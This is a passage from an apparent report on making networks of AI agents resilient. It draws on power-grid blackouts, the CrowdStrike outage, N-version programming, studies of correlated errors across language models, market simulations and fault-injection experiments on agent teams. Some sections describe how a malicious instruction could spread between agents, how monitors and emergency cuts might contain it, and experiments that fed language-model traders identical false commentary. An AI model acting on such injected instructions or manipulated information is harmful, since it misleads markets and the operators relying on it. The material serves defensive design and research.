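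The separation protected the rest of Europe, where the other countries kept their power but had a sudden surplus of about 6,400 MW. Bringing the frequency back to normal took an hour of adjustments, and UCTE described the grid as endangered until then.

The 2006 split of the continental European grid began when the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a line over the river Ems to let a ship pass, according to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*. Its staff assumed, without calculating it, that the grid could still survive the loss of any one further line. Half an hour later, another line was close to its limit, and they made a switching change that they expected to lower its current by about 80 amperes but that raised it by 67. The line tripped almost at once, and 15 seconds later the grid had split into three parts. The device that tripped belonged to a neighbouring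 operator and had a limit of 2,100 amperes, while the one at E.ON's end had a limit of 3,000. E.ON said its dispatchers did not know about the lower setting.

The western island was about 9,000 MW short of meeting its demand, a gap of only 5 per cent, yet it had to cut off customers using 17,000 MW. The difference came mostly from generators that disconnected as the frequency fell to 49 Hz. Many were wind turbines and small plants that had to stay connected only down to 49.5 Hz.

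The north-eastern island had too much power. Wind turbines there disconnected at first, which reduced the surplus, but within minutes they began to reconnect automatically. Polish and Czech power stations cut their output to compensate, and the resulting flows overloaded some lines by as much as 40 per cent. UCTE saw a real danger that the grid would split again.

The separation in January 2021 went much better. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) traces it to an overloaded connection between two halves of a Croatian substation. The Croatian operator's grid model represented the two halves as a single point, so the automatic safety checks could not include the connection. A map of an agent economy that shows a whole platform as one node can hide a bridge link in the same way.

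This split cut 5,800 MW of flow, but the frequency in the north-west fell only to 49.74 Hz. French and Italian schemes disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial load under contracts the customers had signed in advance. Direct-current cables brought in up to 595 MW from Britain and the Nordic countries. These cables can carry power between two grids without synchronizing them, so one grid can supply the other without sharing its frequency swings.

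In a statement on the findings, ENTSO-E (2021) attributed the better outcome partly to lessons from 2006, including a system that shows operators the state of the whole grid in real time. ENTSO-E represents those operators, and the missing flow was also smaller than in 2006, so preparation may not fully explain the improvement. During the split, 5,200 MW of generation still disconnected, some of it against the rules.

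### Spain and Portugal: protection that spread the failure

On 28 April 2025, Spain's problem was high voltage. It was exporting power, so it did not share Italy's reliance on imports. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant disconnected, it stopped holding the voltage down, which brought its neighbours closer to disconnecting too.

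ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the sequence of events to the second. The grid lost 355 MW near Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW around Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW across several provinces a second later. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21, and Spain and Portugal were without power three seconds after that.

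Each of these devices was there to protect equipment. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the full report, some acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Earlier in that half-hour, operators had calmed two bouts of power swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but those steps raised the voltage.

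The emergency load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, argues that it made matters worse, because customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power and disconnecting it raised the voltage again. ENTSO-E's panel is more cautious and concludes that the shedding could not stop a blackout of this kind. The scheme's designers had prepared for a different emergency, a shortage of power. One direct-current link to France, which operators had set to a fixed flow to calm the swings, kept exporting power from Spain until the final collapse.

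The ENTSO-E page *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. The Iberian grid's separation from France probably helped, although the rest of the European grid is far larger and might have stayed stable anyway. The separation came too late to prevent blackouts in Spain and Portugal. Portugal had lost no generators by 12:33:18 but still blacked out along with Spain. Disconnecting the two countries earlier might have prevented Portugal's blackout, but Portugal was importing about 2,000 MW and would have had to shed load quickly.

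### Restarting with outside help

Most power stations need electricity to start. A few can do a "black start", using their own batteries or engines, and then supply others. Restarting is much easier when a neighbouring part of the grid still has power.

In Italy, operators had nearly all of the north running by 8 a.m., with help from France, Switzerland and Slovenia. They had made no significant progress by then in the centre and south, where they relied more on black starts, although communication failures were partly to blame. The whole mainland had power at 5 p.m.

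According to a preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), Spain received power over a line from France 11 minutes after the blackout, and its link to Morocco was live 20 minutes after that. Portugal's only neighbour, Spain, had blacked out too. Two Portuguese power stations managed black starts at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts had failed, and a line from Spain came back at 18:36. Several Spanish regions also failed to restart alone and had to wait for power from neighbouring regions.

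Still, Portugal restored its grid by 00:22, and Spain only at about 4 a.m. Portugal's grid is much smaller, so Spain's later finish doesn't show that the links were useless, but they clearly helped more with starting the recovery than with finishing it. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called the interconnection crucial to recovery and wants more capacity, though it has an obvious interest in the matter. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, ENTSO-E's chair told Reuters that doubling the interconnection capacity would not have prevented the blackout.

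The best argument for keeping links in an agent economy reopenable is that a healthy module can supply clean copies of agents, data and settings to a failed one. An emergency cut should therefore close links without destroying the accounts and permissions needed to reopen them.

### When to cut

Much of an agent module's work can wait, which gives it a large advantage over a grid island. For example, ten minutes in a queue only makes a booking late. But grid failures spread through overload and lost supply, never through false beliefs, so the events above are weak evidence about whether splitting a network of agents would stop a malicious instruction.

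Containing contagion depends mostly on speed. Suppose a bad instruction starts in one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every 10 seconds. It would reach 8 agents after 30 seconds and every agent in a market of 10,000 in under two and a half minutes. The Swiss control room needed ten minutes to make a phone call. People can set the rule beforehand and decide when to reopen the links, but software has to make the cut because people would be too slow.

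The rule should allow some needless splits. If a needless split does 1 unit of damage and an unchecked cascade does 50, splitting is worthwhile once the chance of a cascade exceeds 2 per cent. As with permanent division, only the damage prevented counts, so if the cascade would still do 30 units of damage after the split, the threshold rises to 5 per cent.

False alarms can make a threshold of 2 per cent hard to meet. Suppose a monitor catches every cascade but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks, in a market where a cascade starts once in 1,000 days. If it checks once a day, it raises about ten false alarms for each real one. The chance that an alarm is real is then 9 per cent, so splitting the network is worthwhile even though most alarms are false. If it checks once an hour, it raises about 240 false alarms for each real one, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent, and splitting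 is no longer worthwhile.

But a daily check is too slow for a failure that doubles every 10 seconds. A monitor that checks every 10 seconds makes 8.64 million checks in 1,000 days, and splitting is worthwhile only if no more than 49 of them, or about one in 176,000, are false alarms. Few single signals produce so few false alarms. An operator could require two unrelated signs, such as the same odd instruction in several agents and a jump in rejected payments. This also makes it harder for an attacker to set off false alarms on purpose, which matters because 50 needless splits do as much harm as one cascade.

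A less disruptive first response is justified at a lower probability of a cascade. If a one-minute pause on free-text messages causes a loss of 0.05 and would stop the same cascade, it is worthwhile once the probability reaches 0.1 per cent. Usually a pause only delays the cascade, so it has to come with a check that can finish within the minute.

Stock exchanges have long used pauses of this sort. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems halted trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. The halt did not cover individual shares, some of which kept falling for several minutes.

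China had a worse experience with a rule it introduced in January 2016, which paused share trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached both limits on two days in the first week, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. A likely explanation is that traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. Agents that know the threshold for splitting a network could do the same in milliseconds. An operator can reduce that risk by splitting the network in response to signs of malfunction rather than prices, and perhaps by keeping the exact threshold private, though that makes it harder for the agents' owners to prepare.

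Splitting the network works better against contagion than against other kinds of failure. In an overload like that of the freight-booking agents, the operator should first pause work that can wait. If a faulty update caused the failure, the operator should withdraw it.

### Which links to close

When grid engineers split a network, they keep coherent generators together. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to keep together those that need responses from each other within seconds. For example, a payment agent and the service that checks the buyer's identity should stay on the same side of any cut.

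The engineers' two goals don't apply equally well to agents. If part of a grid imports 400 MW and exports 380 MW, splitting it off leaves it only 20 MW short, because power is interchangeable. If a module receives 400 identity checks an hour and sends out 380 translations, the translations can't replace the checks, so a split deprives it of all 400. Minimising disrupted flow is therefore usually the better goal for agents, with extra weight for anything that other agents can't wait for.

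Module boundaries are the obvious places to cut, but a failure may have crossed one before the alarm is raised. An operator therefore needs a few alternative cuts, planned and tested in advance. Each cut has to close every relevant route, including shared files, because a single link left open can continue to do harm, as Italy's line to Slovenia did.

An operator can still leave some routes open, such as forms with fixed fields, while blocking free text. These forms are roughly like the direct-current cables that helped in 2021. But leaving such a link on a fixed setting is risky, as the Spanish cable that kept exporting in 2025 shows. A standing order to send a neighbour 100 jobs an hour, for example, should lapse when the sender is in trouble.

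Someone must also have the authority to cut links in an emergency. Under German procedures in 2006, dispatchers had to try free switching changes before paying power stations to alter their output, and one of those free changes set off that year's grid failure. Companies that share a platform could agree in advance who may cut which links and who pays if the alarm was false.

### What a module needs to run alone

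Whether part of a network survives a split depends heavily on how much of its supply it loses. Italy lost a quarter of its supply at the split and collapsed, while western Europe lost a twentieth in 2006 and survived. An operator can estimate the equivalent loss for each module of agents by listing what the module receives from outside, how long its stocks would last and what share of its work would stop.

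The module then needs an order for dropping work. Jobs that can wait, like the reservoir pumps, should stop first, followed by work for customers who have accepted interruptions in return for a lower price. The order also has to suit the time of day. Italy's shedding plan assumed daytime demand, and at 3 a.m. there was less load to disconnect. Power Magazine also notes that emergency schemes often disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the houses below them. A module could make the same mistake by suspending a low-priority account that supplies data to everyone else.

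Agents' own automatic cut-offs can make an overload worse. If a platform starts dropping low-priority work when response times reach five seconds, but many agents withdraw at three, those agents leave before the platform has acted, and the remaining agents get slower still. If all the agents have the same time-out, they leave together, which is a form of monoculture. An operator should check whether each automatic cut-off pushes neighbouring agents closer to their own limits. If it does, the agent should have to tolerate more before withdrawing, wait briefly first, or hand over its work in an orderly way. An agent that is spreading a malicious instruction, however, should stop at once.

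How long the module must last depends on the emergency. The unplanned islands of 2006 and 2021 rejoined within about an hour, but restoring supply took up to 16 hours in Spain. A reserve for one hour is much cheaper than one for a day, so an operator might reasonably hold a day's reserve only for services such as payments and identity checks.

Operators have little reason to trust a plan of this kind until they have tested it. After the failed black starts of 2025, the expert panel recommended realistic restart and island tests at least every three years. Agent operators can test far more often, by cutting off one module for ten minutes at a quiet time and later at a busy one. The panel also wanted grid operators and key generators to have 24 hours of communication that doesn't depend on public networks. For agents, the command that reopens a link shouldn't travel over links closed in the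 emergency or need approval from an identity service on the other side.

### Checking a module before it rejoins

While two modules are disconnected, their records diverge. Both may sell the last seat on a flight or spend from the same budget. This is the closest equivalent among agents to two power grids being out of step, and the modules should resolve such conflicts before exchanging new work.

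If contagion caused the failure, the operator also has to check memories, shared files and queued messages for the bad content. A message held at the boundary during the split can restart the failure when the link reopens.

A backlog can do damage even if every message in it is harmless. If a module normally sends its neighbour 90 jobs an hour, a two-hour split leaves 180 jobs waiting. If the neighbour can handle 30 jobs an hour beyond its normal load, it needs six hours to catch up, and releasing the whole queue at once would overload it. Links should reopen one at a time, with a limit on the flow.

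Somebody has to coordinate the reconnection. In 2006, several attempts to rejoin the islands failed because each operator could see only part of the grid, and some local companies reconnected customers without knowing that Europe had split. Agents that reconnect on their own as soon as a link responds would cause the same trouble as the wind turbines did that night. One operator should have the authority to reopen links, and agents should wait for that operator's permission.

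A strict check on reconnection can waste time in an emergency. In 2003, the device that blocked the first Swiss line from reconnecting did so correctly, because the currents at the two ends were too far out of step, but the operators lost valuable minutes trying to close the line. The Swiss control room has since included that mismatch in its safety calculations. An agent platform could likewise show its staff how far two modules' records and queues have diverged, so that they know whether a link will reopen before they try it.

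## Keeping modules from failing for the same reason

Splitting a network in an emergency helps only if some of its modules are still healthy, and a flaw they all share can make them all fail. Modules that run on different models, software, data or settings are less likely to fail together. But real differences between AI models are hard to find, and using several models can mean that some modules don't run on the best one.

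### What a shared fault does to the odds

Suppose ten modules each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If the modules also share a fault that has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of bringing them all down, the chance of total failure is at least 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times as high.

As with suppliers that run on the same model, adding more modules hardly reduces the chance of losing all of them. That chance is about 0.11 per cent a year with two modules and 0.10 per cent with ten. Halving the chance of the shared fault reduces it far more than adding eight modules.

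A common way to summarise the overlap is the effective number of independent modules:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of modules and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. The average loss across n independent modules has 1/n of the variance of a single module's loss, because bad years in some modules coincide with good years in others. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so n correlated modules are only as steady as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten modules are as steady as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than 1/ρ, which is 2.

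This number can understate the risk of total failure. In the first example, the shared fault produces a correlation of only about 0.09, so the ten modules still count as 5.5 independent ones, but the chance of losing all ten has risen from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³. An operator worried about total failure should therefore look for shared faults directly.

Operating experience won't reveal shared faults in time. If a fault causes a failure once in a thousand years on average, 99 out of 100 operators with that fault would not have seen it after ten years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A joint failure probability like 10⁻²⁰ is therefore an assumption that no test could confirm.

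Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, worked out what a shared fault does to the worst years. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the views are their own. As the number of agents grows, the average loss in the worst share (1 − τ) of years approaches

M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

where M is the loss when the common shock happens, p is its yearly chance (no greater than 1 − τ) and μ is the average loss from the agents' separate faults. Suppose M is 30 days of output, p is 0.1 per cent and μ is 0.1 days. The average loss over all years is 0.13 days, but in the worst 1 per cent of years it is 3.1 days. Adding agents evens out the separate faults and leaves the other three days untouched.

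Nagaraj and Lee found two ways to lower this floor when harm is irreversible: preventing the harmful action and reducing the share of agents exposed to the shock. Halving the exposed share works as well as prevention that is half effective. Monitoring that detects the action only after it happens doesn't lower the floor.

### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update to its Falcon software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Many could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

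The computers failed together because they shared a supplier and a release time, not because they had infected or overloaded one another, so a map of the links between the airlines, hospitals and banks involved would not have shown the danger. The crashed machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the outage was serious because so many essential services used the software. A supplier's overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage it could do.

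CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. An operator with ten modules could likewise update one module a day. A flaw that appears within a day would then take down one module instead of ten, if someone checks the first module before updating the second. Staging doesn't catch a dormant flaw, such as a misreading of an invoice format that nobody has used yet. It also leaves the last module without a security fix for nine days, so a fix for a hole that attackers are already using may have to go everywhere at once.

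### Separately written programs

Engineers tried to prevent shared mistakes long before AI agents existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. A computer then runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, without contact with each other. In a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. After supporters of multiversion programming criticized the paper, Knight and Leveson explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight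 & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only this one aspect of the method. Using several versions may still be better than using a single program, even if the versions don't fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screening test. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

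Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. When two programs from the same agent system both had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases 65 per cent of the time. For programs from different systems, the figure was still 55 per cent.

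Majority voting among three programs protected well against unusual errors but poorly against common ones. It cut the average number of failures from 387 per million cases to 131, but more than half of the first figure came from one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. Nearly a third of the trios still failed, on about 416 cases each, probably because of the mistake that so many programs shared.

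The programs in this experiment also shared the specification, and Ron and colleagues traced some of the other failures to an ambiguity in it. Two modules running on different models could misread an unclear refund policy in the same way. Rewriting the policy would be cheaper than paying for a second model and would probably work better.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the overlap directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs and comparing their errors. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 92 per cent of the time on average. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the formula above they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

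In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 smaller open-weight models 529 estimation questions. They collected about 2.5 million answers and measured each error in powers of ten. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

Newer models also share errors. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages in the *FinGREAT* (2026) test, and 27 of those errors were on the same passages, compared with the two or three expected if the models erred independently.

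| Models compared | Study | Error correlation | What two modules would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from the same small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Two different small models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | *FinGREAT* | about 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Two Gemini models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 1.43 |
| Two leading models from different providers | Hossain and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.41 |
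| A leading model and a small open one | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 1.87 |

The rows come from different tasks, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. In the judging experiment, changing provider made almost no difference. The combination with the most independent errors paired a leading model with a small one, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

Whether two models make the same errors may depend more on how capable they are than on who made them. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that corrected a mispriced share. What remained was more similar between more capable models, and a common provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, however, the study could have missed a modest provider effect.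 The larger comparison in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models' errors overlapped more, but shared characteristics mattered there too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between them has been publicly stated. Choosing models from different providers may therefore do very little to keep modules from failing for the same reason.

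Nobody has established why models fail on the same questions. They learn from much of the same text, but some questions are also hard for any model, and answer keys contain errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that errors in the key explained little of the overlap. For an operator, a question that is hard for every model is nearly as bad as a shared flaw in training, since the modules fail together either way.

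Some pairs of models do make different errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), errors by Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checker from a different model family did not make errors more independent than using one from the same family. The largest improvement, 10 points, came from pairing two models of the same family but different sizes, whose errors happened to overlap least.

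An operator should therefore choose a second model by comparing its errors with the first model's on the operator's own tasks. A few hundred tasks with known answers are enough to show a large overlap. The comparison should count cases where both models give the same wrong answer separately from cases where they give different wrong answers, as the measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does. For example, if one agent overprices a share and another underprices it, their trades partly cancel, but two agents with the same wrong price push the market in the same direction.

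### Why companies converge on one model

Each company has a good reason to choose the most accurate model, even if everyone is worse off when they all choose the same one. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem in a 2021 model of algorithmic monoculture, in which employers rank the same applicants. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet serve society worse than noisier, independent judgements.

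Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants, while each employer's own staff wrongly reject 15 per cent. Each employer makes fewer of these mistakes with the tool. But if two employers use it, both wrongly reject the same 10 per cent of good applicants. If their staff decide independently, both reject only about 2 per cent.

Companies that pick agents face the same incentives, which can lead them to converge on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a widely used model is an attractive target for attackers, since one successful method can work against every agent that runs on it. If diversity is worth having, a platform operator or regulator will probably have to require it or pay for it, as with vendors' reliability.

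### AI agents that manage wealth

The most detailed study of what happens when many agents share a model is a market simulation. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled AI agents that manage clients' investments in 20 shares. The simulation repeats four steps each day:

1. Each agent forms a view of which shares will do well. Part of the view is common to all AI providers, part is specific to the agent's own provider and part to its client. Agents also expect recent price trends to continue.
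2. If the client talks to the agent, which is more likely after a big market move, the agent plans to shift money towards the shares it favours.
3. Automatic rules check the risk. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30 per cent halve them once losses exceed 15 per cent.
4. The agents trade, and their combined orders move prices. The effect grows with the square root of the outstanding imbalance, so four times the net selling pushes a price down twice as far.

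The underlying price movements come from real share returns between 1990 and 2022. The providers' market shares match worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent. The main outcome is the size of a five-day market fall that the agents cause about 1 per cent of the time. This fall was 0.62 per cent of the market's value when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

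The agents' views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors by the formula for correlated modules, no matter how many clients the agents had. Having many equal providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because all of them share part of the view.

Even so, the rare market falls were no larger when one provider dominated. An agent that thinks one share is better than another sells the second to buy the first. If many agents hold the same view, they crowd into the same shares, but the total amount invested hardly changes. The whole market falls when agents sell shares for cash, and in this model the risk rules cause most of that selling. Those rules respond to the same volatility whichever provider's AI formed the views. Similarly, generators in Spain disconnected one after another in 2025 because each device protected its own equipment.

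The evidence on crowding is less clear-cut than Kohli's conclusion that model diversity helps against it. When agents acted more strongly on their views, price distortions between shares grew by about a third, while rare market falls stayed about the same size. Even when agents acted strongly on their views, replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced the distortions by only 5 per cent (± 3). Tailoring views more closely to each client reduced them by 15 per cent (± 5).

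### When all the agents read the same false news

Concentrating agents on one provider makes the market fall much further when only that provider is affected, but makes little difference when every provider is. Kohli gave the agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. When it reached only a dominant provider, used by 80 per cent of agents, the market fell by up to 1.05 per cent. When it reached only one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19 per cent. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 or 1.3 per cent, whether there was a dominant provider or ten equal ones.

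Ross and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler market with real language models as traders. With neutral commentary, the models kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Using a mix of models would probably offer little protection if they all read the same false comments, much as buying from several countries gave limited protection when the pandemic hit every country.

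### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market. The last column shows the change in clients' yearly returns, in hundredths of a percentage point, after allowing for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Change in the size of rare market falls | Change for clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (± 5) | +3 (± 22) |
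| More personalised views | +6% (± 3) | +41 (± 13) |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% (± 4) | −226 (± 26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) | +40 (± 13) |
| A cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% (± 4) | 0 (± 21) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% (± 6) | −2 (± 28) |
| The last three together | −63% (± 4) | +36 (± 34) |

The random changes made agents trade far more, at their clients' expense. The cap alone limited trading on nearly 15 per cent of days, but combined with the other two measures it did so on fewer than 1 per cent.

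The best remedy depended on the rule that triggered the selling. For rules that react to volatility, varied settings reduced rare falls by 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. For rules that react to losses, slower trading reduced rare falls by 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for varied settings, which could not be distinguished from zero.

These figures come from a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. It represents other investors only through the effect of orders on prices, so none of them can buy cheap shares or sell ahead of the agents. The combination reduced rare falls by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative assumptions, but its effect on clients was uncertain under all of them. The ranking of the remedies is more useful than the exact percentages.

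Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, while Kohli's results support varying the automatic rules. The two approaches can be combined, because shared rules can also make agents fail together. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents copy one another more under stress, a common risk can appear even when every agent runs a different model and suffers only independent shocks.

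### The case for one good model

Running modules on different models usually means giving some of them a worse model. Suppose an operator can run five modules on one well-tested model, with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a disabling flaw, or on five less-tested models with a 1 per cent chance each. With one model, the operator loses all five modules in 0.1 per cent of years. With five models that fail independently, the operator almost never loses all the modules but loses at least one in about 5 per cent of years. The five models are the better choice only if losing all the modules at once is more than about 50 times as bad as losing one.

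If five modules each serve separate customers, total failure may be only about five times as bad as one module failing, in which case using a single model is clearly better. For payments, where total failure stops the whole market, 50 times as bad is plausible. The example also overstates the benefit of using different models, because real models' flaws are not independent.

Five models also take more work to check than one. An operator with 500 hours for testing can spend them all on one model or 100 on each of five, and has to test again after every update. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the cost of N separate programs at about N times the cost of one, though language models have made each one much cheaper to write. In the coding experiment, 27 of the 48 programs had no failures, including every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening.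 Someone who found one of those through further testing would have done better than someone using an average trio.

Combining answers has a mixed record too. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than the best single model. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three leading models together were right 93.3 per cent of the time, and adding weaker models lowered that to 91.5 per cent. In the other, adding weaker models raised accuracy from 68.0 to 71.3 per cent. These experiments measure the accuracy of a combined answer, not whether part of a system keeps working when another part fails, which is the purpose of modules.

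Whether modules should run different models also depends on the kind of harm. If a break-in at any module would expose the same customer records, using five models gives an attacker five chances to find a weakness, so the operator should use the most secure model everywhere. Diversity is better suited to services where the main risk is that everything stops at once.

A reasonable compromise is to run the best model in every module and keep a different one ready for essential services. This works well for an outage, which everyone notices, but less well for errors that are hard to notice. Claude Fable 5.1 got 35 of the financial passages wrong, and GPT-6 Astra was right on only 8 of those, so a second opinion from it would have missed most of the mistakes.

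### What to map and what to vary first

An operator first needs to know what the modules share. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that turns the model's outputs into actions, and a scaffold of tools and memory. Two agents with different models can still share a harness and its bugs. Nagaraj and Lee recommend keeping an inventory of shared models, standard instructions, tool definitions and reference data, and rechecking the agents whenever a model's version changes.

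The sensible order for making modules differ depends on how much risk each change removes for its cost. Most operators could start with something like this:

| Order | Shared layer | What to record | How to make modules differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates | Who can change the software, and when | Update one module at a time |
| 2 | Cut-off rules | Loss limits, time-outs and retry delays | Vary the settings and slow down large sales |
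| 3 | Data and instructions | Feeds, shared files and written policies | Add an independent source for critical facts |
| 4 | Tools and providers | Payment, identity and cloud services, and the harness | Keep a tested alternative for essential services |
| 5 | Model | The version and the model it derives from | Add a backup whose measured errors differ |
| 6 | Training method | Whatever the developer discloses | Use it to choose the backup, since few operators can change it |

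The first two changes cost little and need no new supplier. Diversifying data comes before diversifying models because a false report can mislead every model that reads it. The second data source has to be independent, so two news feeds that copy the same agency count as one source.

Some operators should take these steps in a different order. If a single model provider handles all of a market's payments, adding a second provider is urgent, whatever it costs. If an agent can do irreversible damage, the operator should remove its permission to do so before taking any of these steps.

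An operator with two models also has to decide whether to give each module its own model or mix them. Suppose two modules have six agents each, and each agent handles 60 jobs an hour out of a possible 100. If each module has its own model, a flaw in one model stops only one module. If both modules contain three agents running each model, the flaw leaves each module with three working agents and 360 jobs an hour. Three agents can handle only 300, so both modules fail. At 50 jobs an hour per agent, both mixed modules would survive. Keeping each model in its own module is therefore safer unless every module has enough reserve to lose half of its agents.

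## Testing a structure on groups of AI agents

Most of the evidence on structure so far comes from species, banks and power stations. Researchers can also test structures on AI agents by deliberately making one agent or message fail and recording what happens to the rest of the group. In these experiments, unchecked errors often spread through a whole team, and adding a second route for important information protected the result better than changing the model did. They provide much less evidence about modules, so operators who plan to use modules should test them before launch.

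### When one agent or message fails

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six ready-made teams of two to five agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging written answers. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by putting mistakes into its messages. Chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7 per cent of their performance on average. Groups in which all the agents talk to each other lost 10.5 per cent, and hierarchies lost 5.5 per cent.

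A larger and newer experiment seems to contradict this. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks, such as using shopping sites and repairing software, to teams running on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. They damaged messages rather than agents, so some messages arrived late, incomplete or altered, and others never arrived. Chains then completed 3.3 per cent of tasks and hierarchies 3.2 per cent. The same chain completed 53.0 per cent when it had one extra link, which carried the worker's findings straight to the agent that made the final decision.

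The two experiments used "hierarchy" for different structures. In Huang's hierarchies, several agents worked on the same problem and a higher-level agent saw all their answers. In Zhou's, a supervisor relied on a single worker. A designer therefore learns very little from the label, and it is more useful to ask whether a correct version of the information can still reach the final agent after something fails.

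Even the extra link helped only when the failure came after the point where it branched off. It raised success by 66.5 percentage points when the message carrying the worker's findings was lost, but made a difference of less than one point when an earlier message was lost, before the worker had any findings to send. The second route added little protection against that earlier failure because both routes depended on the same source, as can happen with two suppliers.

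Some teams recovered without a second route because an agent fetched the data again. In 110 runs of website-administration tasks on DeepSeek, chains and hierarchies lost the result of a tool the worker had used. The worker later fetched fresh data in 82 of those runs, of which 74 succeeded, and all 28 runs in which it did not fetch fresh data failed.

The 3 per cent success rate probably makes ordinary chains look much more fragile than they are, because Zhou and colleagues put a fault into every run they counted, usually in the only message that carried the findings. For some tasks they also required the final agent to have received the supporting evidence, so a run could fail even if its answer was right.

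### How far a false claim travels

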